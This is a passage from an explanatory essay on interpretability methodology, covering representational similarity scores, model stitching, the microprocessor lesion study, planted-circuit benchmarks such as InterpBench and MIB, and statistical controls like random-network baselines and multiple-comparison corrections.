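Dujmović and colleagues showed in 2022 that this can happen in practice. They added marks to images so that a mark's position indicated the image's category, and arranged the positions so that the distances between them mimicked those in another system's representations. Networks that relied on the marks then had high RSA scores with systems that couldn't have used them, which the researchers called a *mimic effect*. They also found that the scores could change considerably with the choice of test images, so even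 a well-measured score may hold only for one set of inputs.

Many comparisons between networks and brains are weakened because they use photographs whose features are correlated. Comparisons between two language models have the same weakness if sentence type and length are correlated in the test, for example because every question is longer than every statement.

### Choosing better inputs and checking behaviour

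Researchers can detect many of these problems more easily if they choose the inputs for the comparison. If they added photographs of animals on roads and vehicles on grass, the network that represents backgrounds would place a cat on a road near the cars, and the one that represents objects would place it near the other cats. In the example with bright pictures, they could use only bright ones. Networks F and J would then have a CKA of 1, because only the number of objects varies. G would give every picture the same activations, which would show that it doesn't represent whether the number is odd.

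These examples depend on knowing which features to separate. If researchers don't know, they can search for inputs on which the models disagree, as with the ambiguous digits described earlier. Kriegeskorte told the Zuckerman Institute that this approach could be used for many processes besides vision. With RSA, they would look for pairs of inputs that one model places close together and another places far apart. Such pairs show where the two models differ, but a score based only on them would exaggerate how much the models differ on ordinary inputs.

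Benchmarks can help in choosing a measure. Kornblith and colleagues' test of matching layers is simple, but a measure can pass it and still miss a small direction that the network needs. Klabunde and colleagues later built a larger benchmark, ReSi, with six kinds of test on networks for images, language and graphs. No measure did best on all of them, so it makes sense to choose one that has done well on a similar problem.

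Researchers should also compare how the systems behave, preferably one input at a time. Storrs and Kriegeskorte describe a study in which image networks predicted which categories monkeys and people would confuse, but not which individual images. The confusions between categories had made the systems look more alike than they were.

A more direct test is *model stitching*, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015. Researchers run the early layers of one network, pass the result through a small trained layer, and feed it into the later layers of another. If the combined network does well, the second network can use what the first represents. Huh and colleagues cite a study in which a single linear layer was enough to connect a vision model to a language model, which could then describe pictures and answer questions about them.

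As with probes, the trained layer used in stitching may itself perform some of the computation needed for the test. It could also pass on only the information needed for the test and hide other differences between the networks. Researchers can check how much the trained layer contributes by stitching in a network with random weights. They can also test the combined network on tasks that the connecting layer was not trained for. With Networks F and G, the combined network would pass a test of brightness alone but fail a test of whether the number of objects was odd.

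## Do these methods give the right answer when the answer is known?

Disputes about lesions, probes and similarity scores are hard to settle because nobody knows how large trained networks really work. Researchers can instead test a method on a system they already understand, or on one with nothing for it to find.

### A microprocessor as the test subject

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a computer chip with 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches). Engineers understand this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, then moves to the next. An instruction might be to add two numbers held in *registers*, small stores inside the chip. The transistors form logic gates, and the gates form larger parts such as adders. Good methods should have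 revealed some of this structure.

The researchers simulated the whole chip as it started up three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each game as a behaviour. They counted each switch from off to on as a spike, like a neuron firing.

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several types | The chip has one physical type of transistor, though some of the groups had distinct roles |
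| Tuning curves | Some transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel | The five shown as examples do not directly control brightness |
| Correlations among 64 transistors | Pairs seemed almost independent, but the whole group did not | Very simple interactions produce this pattern, which also occurs in brains |
| Average activity of each region | Regions had their own rhythms | The rhythms are by-products |
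| Predicting one region's activity from another's past | Registers influence the accumulator, but in *Pitfall* not the reverse | Influence runs both ways |
| Dimension reduction | Some components followed the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip computes |

The tuning to brightness probably arose because both the screen and the transistors' activity changed with the stage of the game. Jonas and Kording extracted six components because that number gave the most interpretable results. They then compared the components with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, which someone studying an unfamiliar chip could not have done.

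### Why there is no *Donkey Kong* transistor

Jonas and Kording also lesioned the chip by forcing each transistor on, one at a time, and checking whether each game still drew its first picture. (Their counts add up to one more than 3,510.)

| Games that failed to start | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| One | 186 | 5% |

Transistors perform simple operations that any program can use, so a transistor needed only for *Donkey Kong* among the three games isn't specialised for that game. Suppose a lesion stops an adder from carrying a 1 into the fourth binary digit. The chip can still add 5 and 2, because 0101 + 0010 = 0111 needs no carry, but when it adds 7 and 1 it gets 0000 instead of 1000. If *Donkey Kong* is the only one of the three games that needs this carry to start up, only *Donkey Kong* fails, but a fourth game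 that needed the carry would fail too.

Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the chip repeated a single operation. For example, a researcher who tested many sums could find that the lesioned chip fails only on those with a particular carry, which would reveal what the lesioned transistor does. The same reasoning applies to a neuron in a language model whose loss impairs one of three tasks.

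### Is a trained network more like a chip or a brain?

Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that the study divided neuroscientists. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison with the brain "provocative, but misleading". His reasons apply only partly to artificial networks.

| Property | Microprocessor | Brain | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
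| Responds identically to identical input | Yes | No | Usually |
| Has backups for damaged parts | Few | Many | Many |
| Rewires itself with experience | No | Yes | Only during training |
| Keeps programs separate from hardware | Yes | No | Partly |
| Origin | Design | Evolution and learning | Design and learning |

The fourth answer is "partly." A network's weights hold the procedures it has learned, but the same weights can translate or write code depending on the prompt, much as a chip does different things depending on the game it runs.

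The chip has fewer backups than a large neural network, so lesions disrupt it more. Forcing on a single transistor stopped at least one game in 55% of cases, whereas losing a single neuron from a large network usually does no obvious harm. The counts from the chip are therefore a poor guide to how a language model would respond. But the mistake behind the "*Donkey Kong* transistor" can occur in any system whose parts perform operations that several behaviours share, and language models have such parts. Backups also make lesions harder to interpret.

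Sejnowski's objection is more convincing against the conclusion that these methods fail everywhere. Dimension reduction looks for weighted combinations of activity, which artificial neurons compute, whereas logic gates work quite differently. In the study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters, population methods led to predictions that later experiments confirmed.

### Artificial networks as a test bed

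*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes testing neuroscience's methods on artificial networks, which resemble brains more than a chip does and allow any experiment. Some methods don't suit these networks. For example, researchers could study correlations in random noise only if they added the noise themselves.

Lindsay grades each test by whether the analysis produces nothing interpretable, an interpretable result that is too vague to act on, a result that suggests a specific experiment, or a result that the experiment then confirms. For example, an analysis might split the activity of a network that classifies handwritten digits under different kinds of visual noise into components for the digit and components for the noise. If the split is right, removing the noise components should make the network more accurate.

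Nobody knows in advance how such a network works. Lindsay considers this an advantage, because researchers who know the answer may steer the analysis towards it, and examples made by hand tend to contain only the simple mechanisms people already expect. Lindsay and David Bau later argued for such tests in a paper, which Northeastern University's *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* summarises.

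The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* describes a network that Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained to recognise faces and objects. Lesions showed that some units served only one of these tasks. The researchers then tried food as a comparison, expecting no specialised units because nobody had found a food area in the brain. Lesions revealed units specialised for food anyway, and other teams have since found food areas in people's brains.

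But a correct prediction can come from a wrong account of the mechanism. In Networks A and B, someone with either account could correctly predict that switching off neuron 2 would disrupt "not good". To find out how often a method gives the wrong account, we also need networks whose mechanism we know.

### Building circuits into a network

One way to get a network whose workings are known is to write the program first. Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. The resulting network carries out the program but is very unlike a trained one. Most of its weights and activations are zero, and it has no superposition. A method could do well on it by exploiting these peculiarities.

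In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made more realistic networks by training them to follow a known program. They decided in advance which part of each network should perform each step. During training, they applied activation patching to those parts and rewarded the network when its output changed as the program's would.

This doesn't guarantee the right circuit. Suppose the program calculates 3*x* + 2, and the network, which adds up three activations, should calculate it with neuron 1 alone. Training might produce the activations 3*x* + 2, *x* and −*x*. The table shows a run on *x* = 1, with activations copied from a run on *x* = 2.

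| Neuron copied | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 1, −1 | 5 |
| Neuron 1 | 8, 1, −1 | 8 |
| Neuron 2 | 5, 2, −1 | 6 |

The network passes any test of neuron 1, but intervening on neuron 2 also affects the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also penalised changes caused by parts outside the intended circuit. Their collection has 86 small transformers, of which 85 follow Tracr programs and one names the person who receives something.

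Five methods were tested on 16 of the networks. Each method ranks the connections between parts by importance. A score of 1 means that every connection in the true circuit ranks above every other connection, and a random ranking scores about 0.5.

| Method | How it ranks connections | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Cuts connections one at a time and checks the output | Best overall |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | Estimates each connection's effect from several small changes | No significant difference from ACDC |
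| Subnetwork probing of connections | Learns which connections to switch off | Close behind |
| Subnetwork probing of parts | Learns which parts to switch off | Clearly worse than ACDC |
| Basic attribution patching | Estimates each effect from one small change | Poor |

A randomly chosen score from ACDC would be higher than one from subnetwork probing of parts about 74% of the time. Known answers made it possible to tell these two methods apart, whereas earlier comparisons, which used circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, had found no clear difference. On one network, however, every method except basic attribution patching beat ACDC.

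### Why planted circuits may mislead

The ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues trained the networks. After this training, small changes to a part of a network had very little effect on its output, which puts methods that rely on small changes at a disadvantage. These methods might do better on ordinary models.

The parts outside the circuits are also not all inactive. Replacing their activations with averages had no effect, but for some parts the researchers did see an effect when they used zeros. Such a part can add the same constant on every input, which training does not penalise, and setting its activations to zero removes that constant.

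The largest difference from real models is that each network performs only one task, so it has little need to store many features in overlapping directions. The network that names recipients has six layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers, compared with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. Training also rewards the network for changing its output when someone swaps a part of the circuit, which discourages the components found in language models that take over for others or counteract them.

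Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which fails on these easy cases will also fail on the most advanced models. This is mostly reasonable, except when the method fails because of the unusual way the test networks were trained. Success is weaker evidence, because a method that finds the only circuit in a tiny network may not find one of thousands in a large one.

### Comparing methods on ordinary models

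The benchmark *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests interpretability methods on one model with a planted circuit and four ordinary language models of up to 8 billion parameters. The tasks are naming a recipient, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions.

For ordinary models, the benchmark can't check a proposed circuit against the truth. It measures *faithfulness* instead:

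faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything off) / (full model's score − score with everything off)

The score here is how far the right answer leads the answer to an altered question. If the lead is 4 in the full model, 0 with every component off and 3 with only the circuit on, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75. A circuit that leaves out parts opposing the right answer might have a lead of 5 and a faithfulness of 1.25. Mueller and colleagues therefore report two measures. One rewards circuits that do the task well, and the other penalises faithfulness above or below 1. The second suits someone who wants to explain the whole model, including the parts that make it worse at the task. Both measures average over circuits of many sizes, so nobody can make a method look better by choosing a convenient size.

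On this benchmark, attribution methods and methods that learn what to switch off were best at finding circuits. A separate set of tests measured how well methods find the directions that carry a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer. *Distributed alignment search*, the trained search in the earlier dispute about misleading patches, performed best on these tests. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the plain entries of the activation vectors.

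*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants to a later competition improved on these results. Combining several circuit-finding methods helped, as did discarding parts whose contribution was unstable. Nonlinear methods were substantially better at locating variables.

Some of that last improvement may come from the greater flexibility of nonlinear methods rather than from a more accurate account of the model. A method succeeds on these tests if patching its features changes the output as expected, and distributed alignment search trains its directions to produce this change. A patch can produce this change through a pathway that the model never uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also cites work by Sutter and colleagues (2025) in which methods of this general kind produced explanations even for random networks.

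### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels whose activity was significantly related to the photographs. These were false positives, which appeared because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of voxels they tested.

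A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. Suppose we test 100,000 neurons for a response to deception and count each one with *p* < 0.01 as a hit. If none of them responds to deception, we should still expect 100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 false hits. Someone who then examined the ten strongest could probably find a plausible but false explanation of how several of them relate to deception.

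Most hits can be false even when some of the neurons do respond to deception. If 200 neurons respond and the test detects 150 of them, it will also wrongly pick out about 998 of the other 99,800, so only 13% of the hits are real.

The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here it becomes 0.01 / 100,000, or one in ten million, which keeps the probability of even one false hit at or below 1%. It also misses many weak effects. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure accepts some false hits but limits their expected share. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold that rises along the list. For five tests and a limit of 5%:

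| *p*-value | Threshold | Bonferroni (0.01) | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | Keep | Keep |
| 0.012 | 0.02 | Reject | Keep |
| 0.025 | 0.03 | Reject | Keep |
| 0.200 | 0.04 | Reject | Reject |
| 0.600 | 0.05 | Reject | Reject |

These corrections deal with chance. They don't help when a network really does contain the pattern, but for an uninteresting reason.

### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

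*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the salmon experiment on BERT with random weights. This network had learned nothing, but a probe trained on its activations could still predict better than chance whether a sentence from a film review was positive. Random weights still turn "wonderful" and "terrible" into different vectors, so a probe can learn which words go with praise.

The fair comparison is therefore with randomised copies of the network, not with guessing. If *r* of *B* randomised copies score at least as well as the trained network, then

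*p* = (1 + *r*) / (*B* + 1)

With 100 copies, none of which matches the trained network, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get below 0.05.

This comparison changed the results of three probing studies:

- **Sentiment:** Every layer of trained BERT beat guessing, but none was significantly better than the randomised copies.
- **Parts of speech:** Only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than the copies.
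- **Geography:** A probe of Pythia-160m, a small language model, predicted the latitude and longitude of named places. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly.

The geography test kept the trained word vectors and randomised everything else, so it shows that the later layers added something to what those vectors contain. The sentiment probe, trained and tested on 1,000 sentences, can't separate what BERT has learned from what is already in the words, so its result doesn't show that BERT lacks information about sentiment.

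*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test of sparse autoencoders, comparing trained and randomised Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether the right words were marked in new passages. The scores were often similar for trained and random models, especially the larger ones. They fell to about chance only when the researchers replaced every word with new random noise each time it appeared.

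The randomised and trained models had different features. One feature in a randomised model responded to the word "small", and another to "tasks". Such features are easy to describe, so they score well. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of those features were still easy to describe. A measure of how many different words activate a feature showed this difference, but the standard score did not.

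The study therefore shows that a high average score isn't evidence that sparse autoencoders have learned something about trained models. As Heap and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that they learn nothing. High scores for descriptions of neurons have the same limitation, since a neuron that responds to one word can be easy to describe whether or not the network does anything interesting with it.

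### Choosing the right baseline

Each baseline rules out a different explanation:

| Baseline | What the trained network must beat |
|---|---|
| All weights random | What the inputs and the network's design provide |
| Word vectors trained, other weights random | What the word vectors provide |
| Activations rotated | What arbitrary directions provide |
| Labels shuffled | What the method can find by chance |
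| Network partly trained | What the network had learned by an earlier stage |

Rotation is useful for testing claims about individual neurons. It mixes the neurons together but leaves all the distances unchanged, as with Network D. If the mixtures are as easy to describe as the original neurons, the original neurons aren't special.

Comparing a trained network with a random one can show that training made a difference, but two incompatible accounts of the trained network could both pass this test. A researcher should also test the best rival account. For example, someone who thinks a direction represents truth should compare it with one that merely makes the network more likely to output the word "True".

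### Selecting and testing on the same data

Researchers can also fool themselves with *circular analysis*, using the same data to choose a result and to confirm it. Suppose none of 100,000 neurons distinguishes honest from deceptive answers, and we select the 100 with the largest differences in our sample. Their differences in that sample will average about 3.4 times the typical size of chance variation, but in new data the average will be close to zero.

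Setting some data aside and using it only once, for the final test, prevents researchers from adjusting their methods to the test. Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set, which for one task contains names and objects that don't occur in the public data. A private test set does not remove a misleading pattern that also occurs in the public data, such as deceptive answers always being longer than honest ones.

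*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* describes a broader kind of circularity, in which researchers present a consequence of something already known as a new discovery. It estimates that this has affected more than three thousand studies of brain networks over a decade. It proposes building existing knowledge into a model and testing whether the new finding goes beyond that knowledge. In a language model, features for related topics might lie close together only because their words often occur together. A researcher could check this with artificial text that has the same word frequencies and co-occurrences but no coherent meaning.

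### Stating how uncertain the result is

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting a range of explanations when the evidence doesn't single one out. For Network C, this means reporting that neuron 1 works with either neuron 2 or neuron 3. Researchers can also repeat an analysis on random samples of their prompts. An attention head that appears in the circuit in 97 of 100 repeats deserves more confidence than one that appears in 40, though both might appear in a diagram based on a single run.

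The choice of analysis is another source of uncertainty. In one neuroscience study, research groups given the same brain data and question reached different results. Interpretability researchers could vary the type of ablation, the random seed and the measure of success, and report how much the answer changes.

Better methods may not remove the need for statistical controls, because many of the improvements so far, such as less powerful probes and random baselines, are statistical controls. However, researchers exploring for ideas can browse thousands of neurons without correcting for anything, provided that they later test those ideas on new data.

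### Would stricter rules of inference help?

Hu and colleagues propose a more general remedy in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They argue that researchers often move too quickly from one kind of evidence to a stronger claim, and set out six principles to prevent this. We can test these principles on the microprocessor, where we know the answer.

| Question behind the principle | Answer for the microprocessor |
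|---|---|
| Does the result depend on how we measured it? | Possibly, since forcing a transistor off might have a different effect from forcing it on |
| Have we chosen the right kind of part? | Adders and registers explain more than single transistors |
| Does the system use the information? | Tuning to brightness does not show that a transistor controls brightness |
| What does the part do? | Stopping one game doesn't tell us |
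| How do the parts work together? | We would have to trace how each digit of a sum affects the next |
| What stays the same under other conditions? | A "*Donkey Kong* transistor" may be needed for a fourth game |

Anyone who followed these principles would have avoided announcing a *Donkey Kong* transistor, but would not have learned from them to look for an adder. Jonas and Kording say they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip had them. The idea of looking for a particular component like this has to come from a theory of what the system computes.

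For the last principle, Hu and colleagues suggest looking for what stays the same across tasks, model sizes and random starting weights, because details that change may be accidents of one network. This is sensible, but it also needs a control, because stability doesn't show that a network has learned anything. In a study described earlier, untrained language models were even more alike than trained ones. Features for single words may also recur across random networks, because every network receives the same words.

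Hu and colleagues support their argument with past studies in which a hasty conclusion turned out to be wrong or incomplete. These cases show that such mistakes happen, but not that researchers who follow the principles make fewer of them. To test that directly, researchers could plant a particular circuit in some networks and leave it out of others. Several teams would analyse the same networks, with only half the teams following the principles. The organisers could count how often each group found the circuit and how often it reported one that wasn't there.
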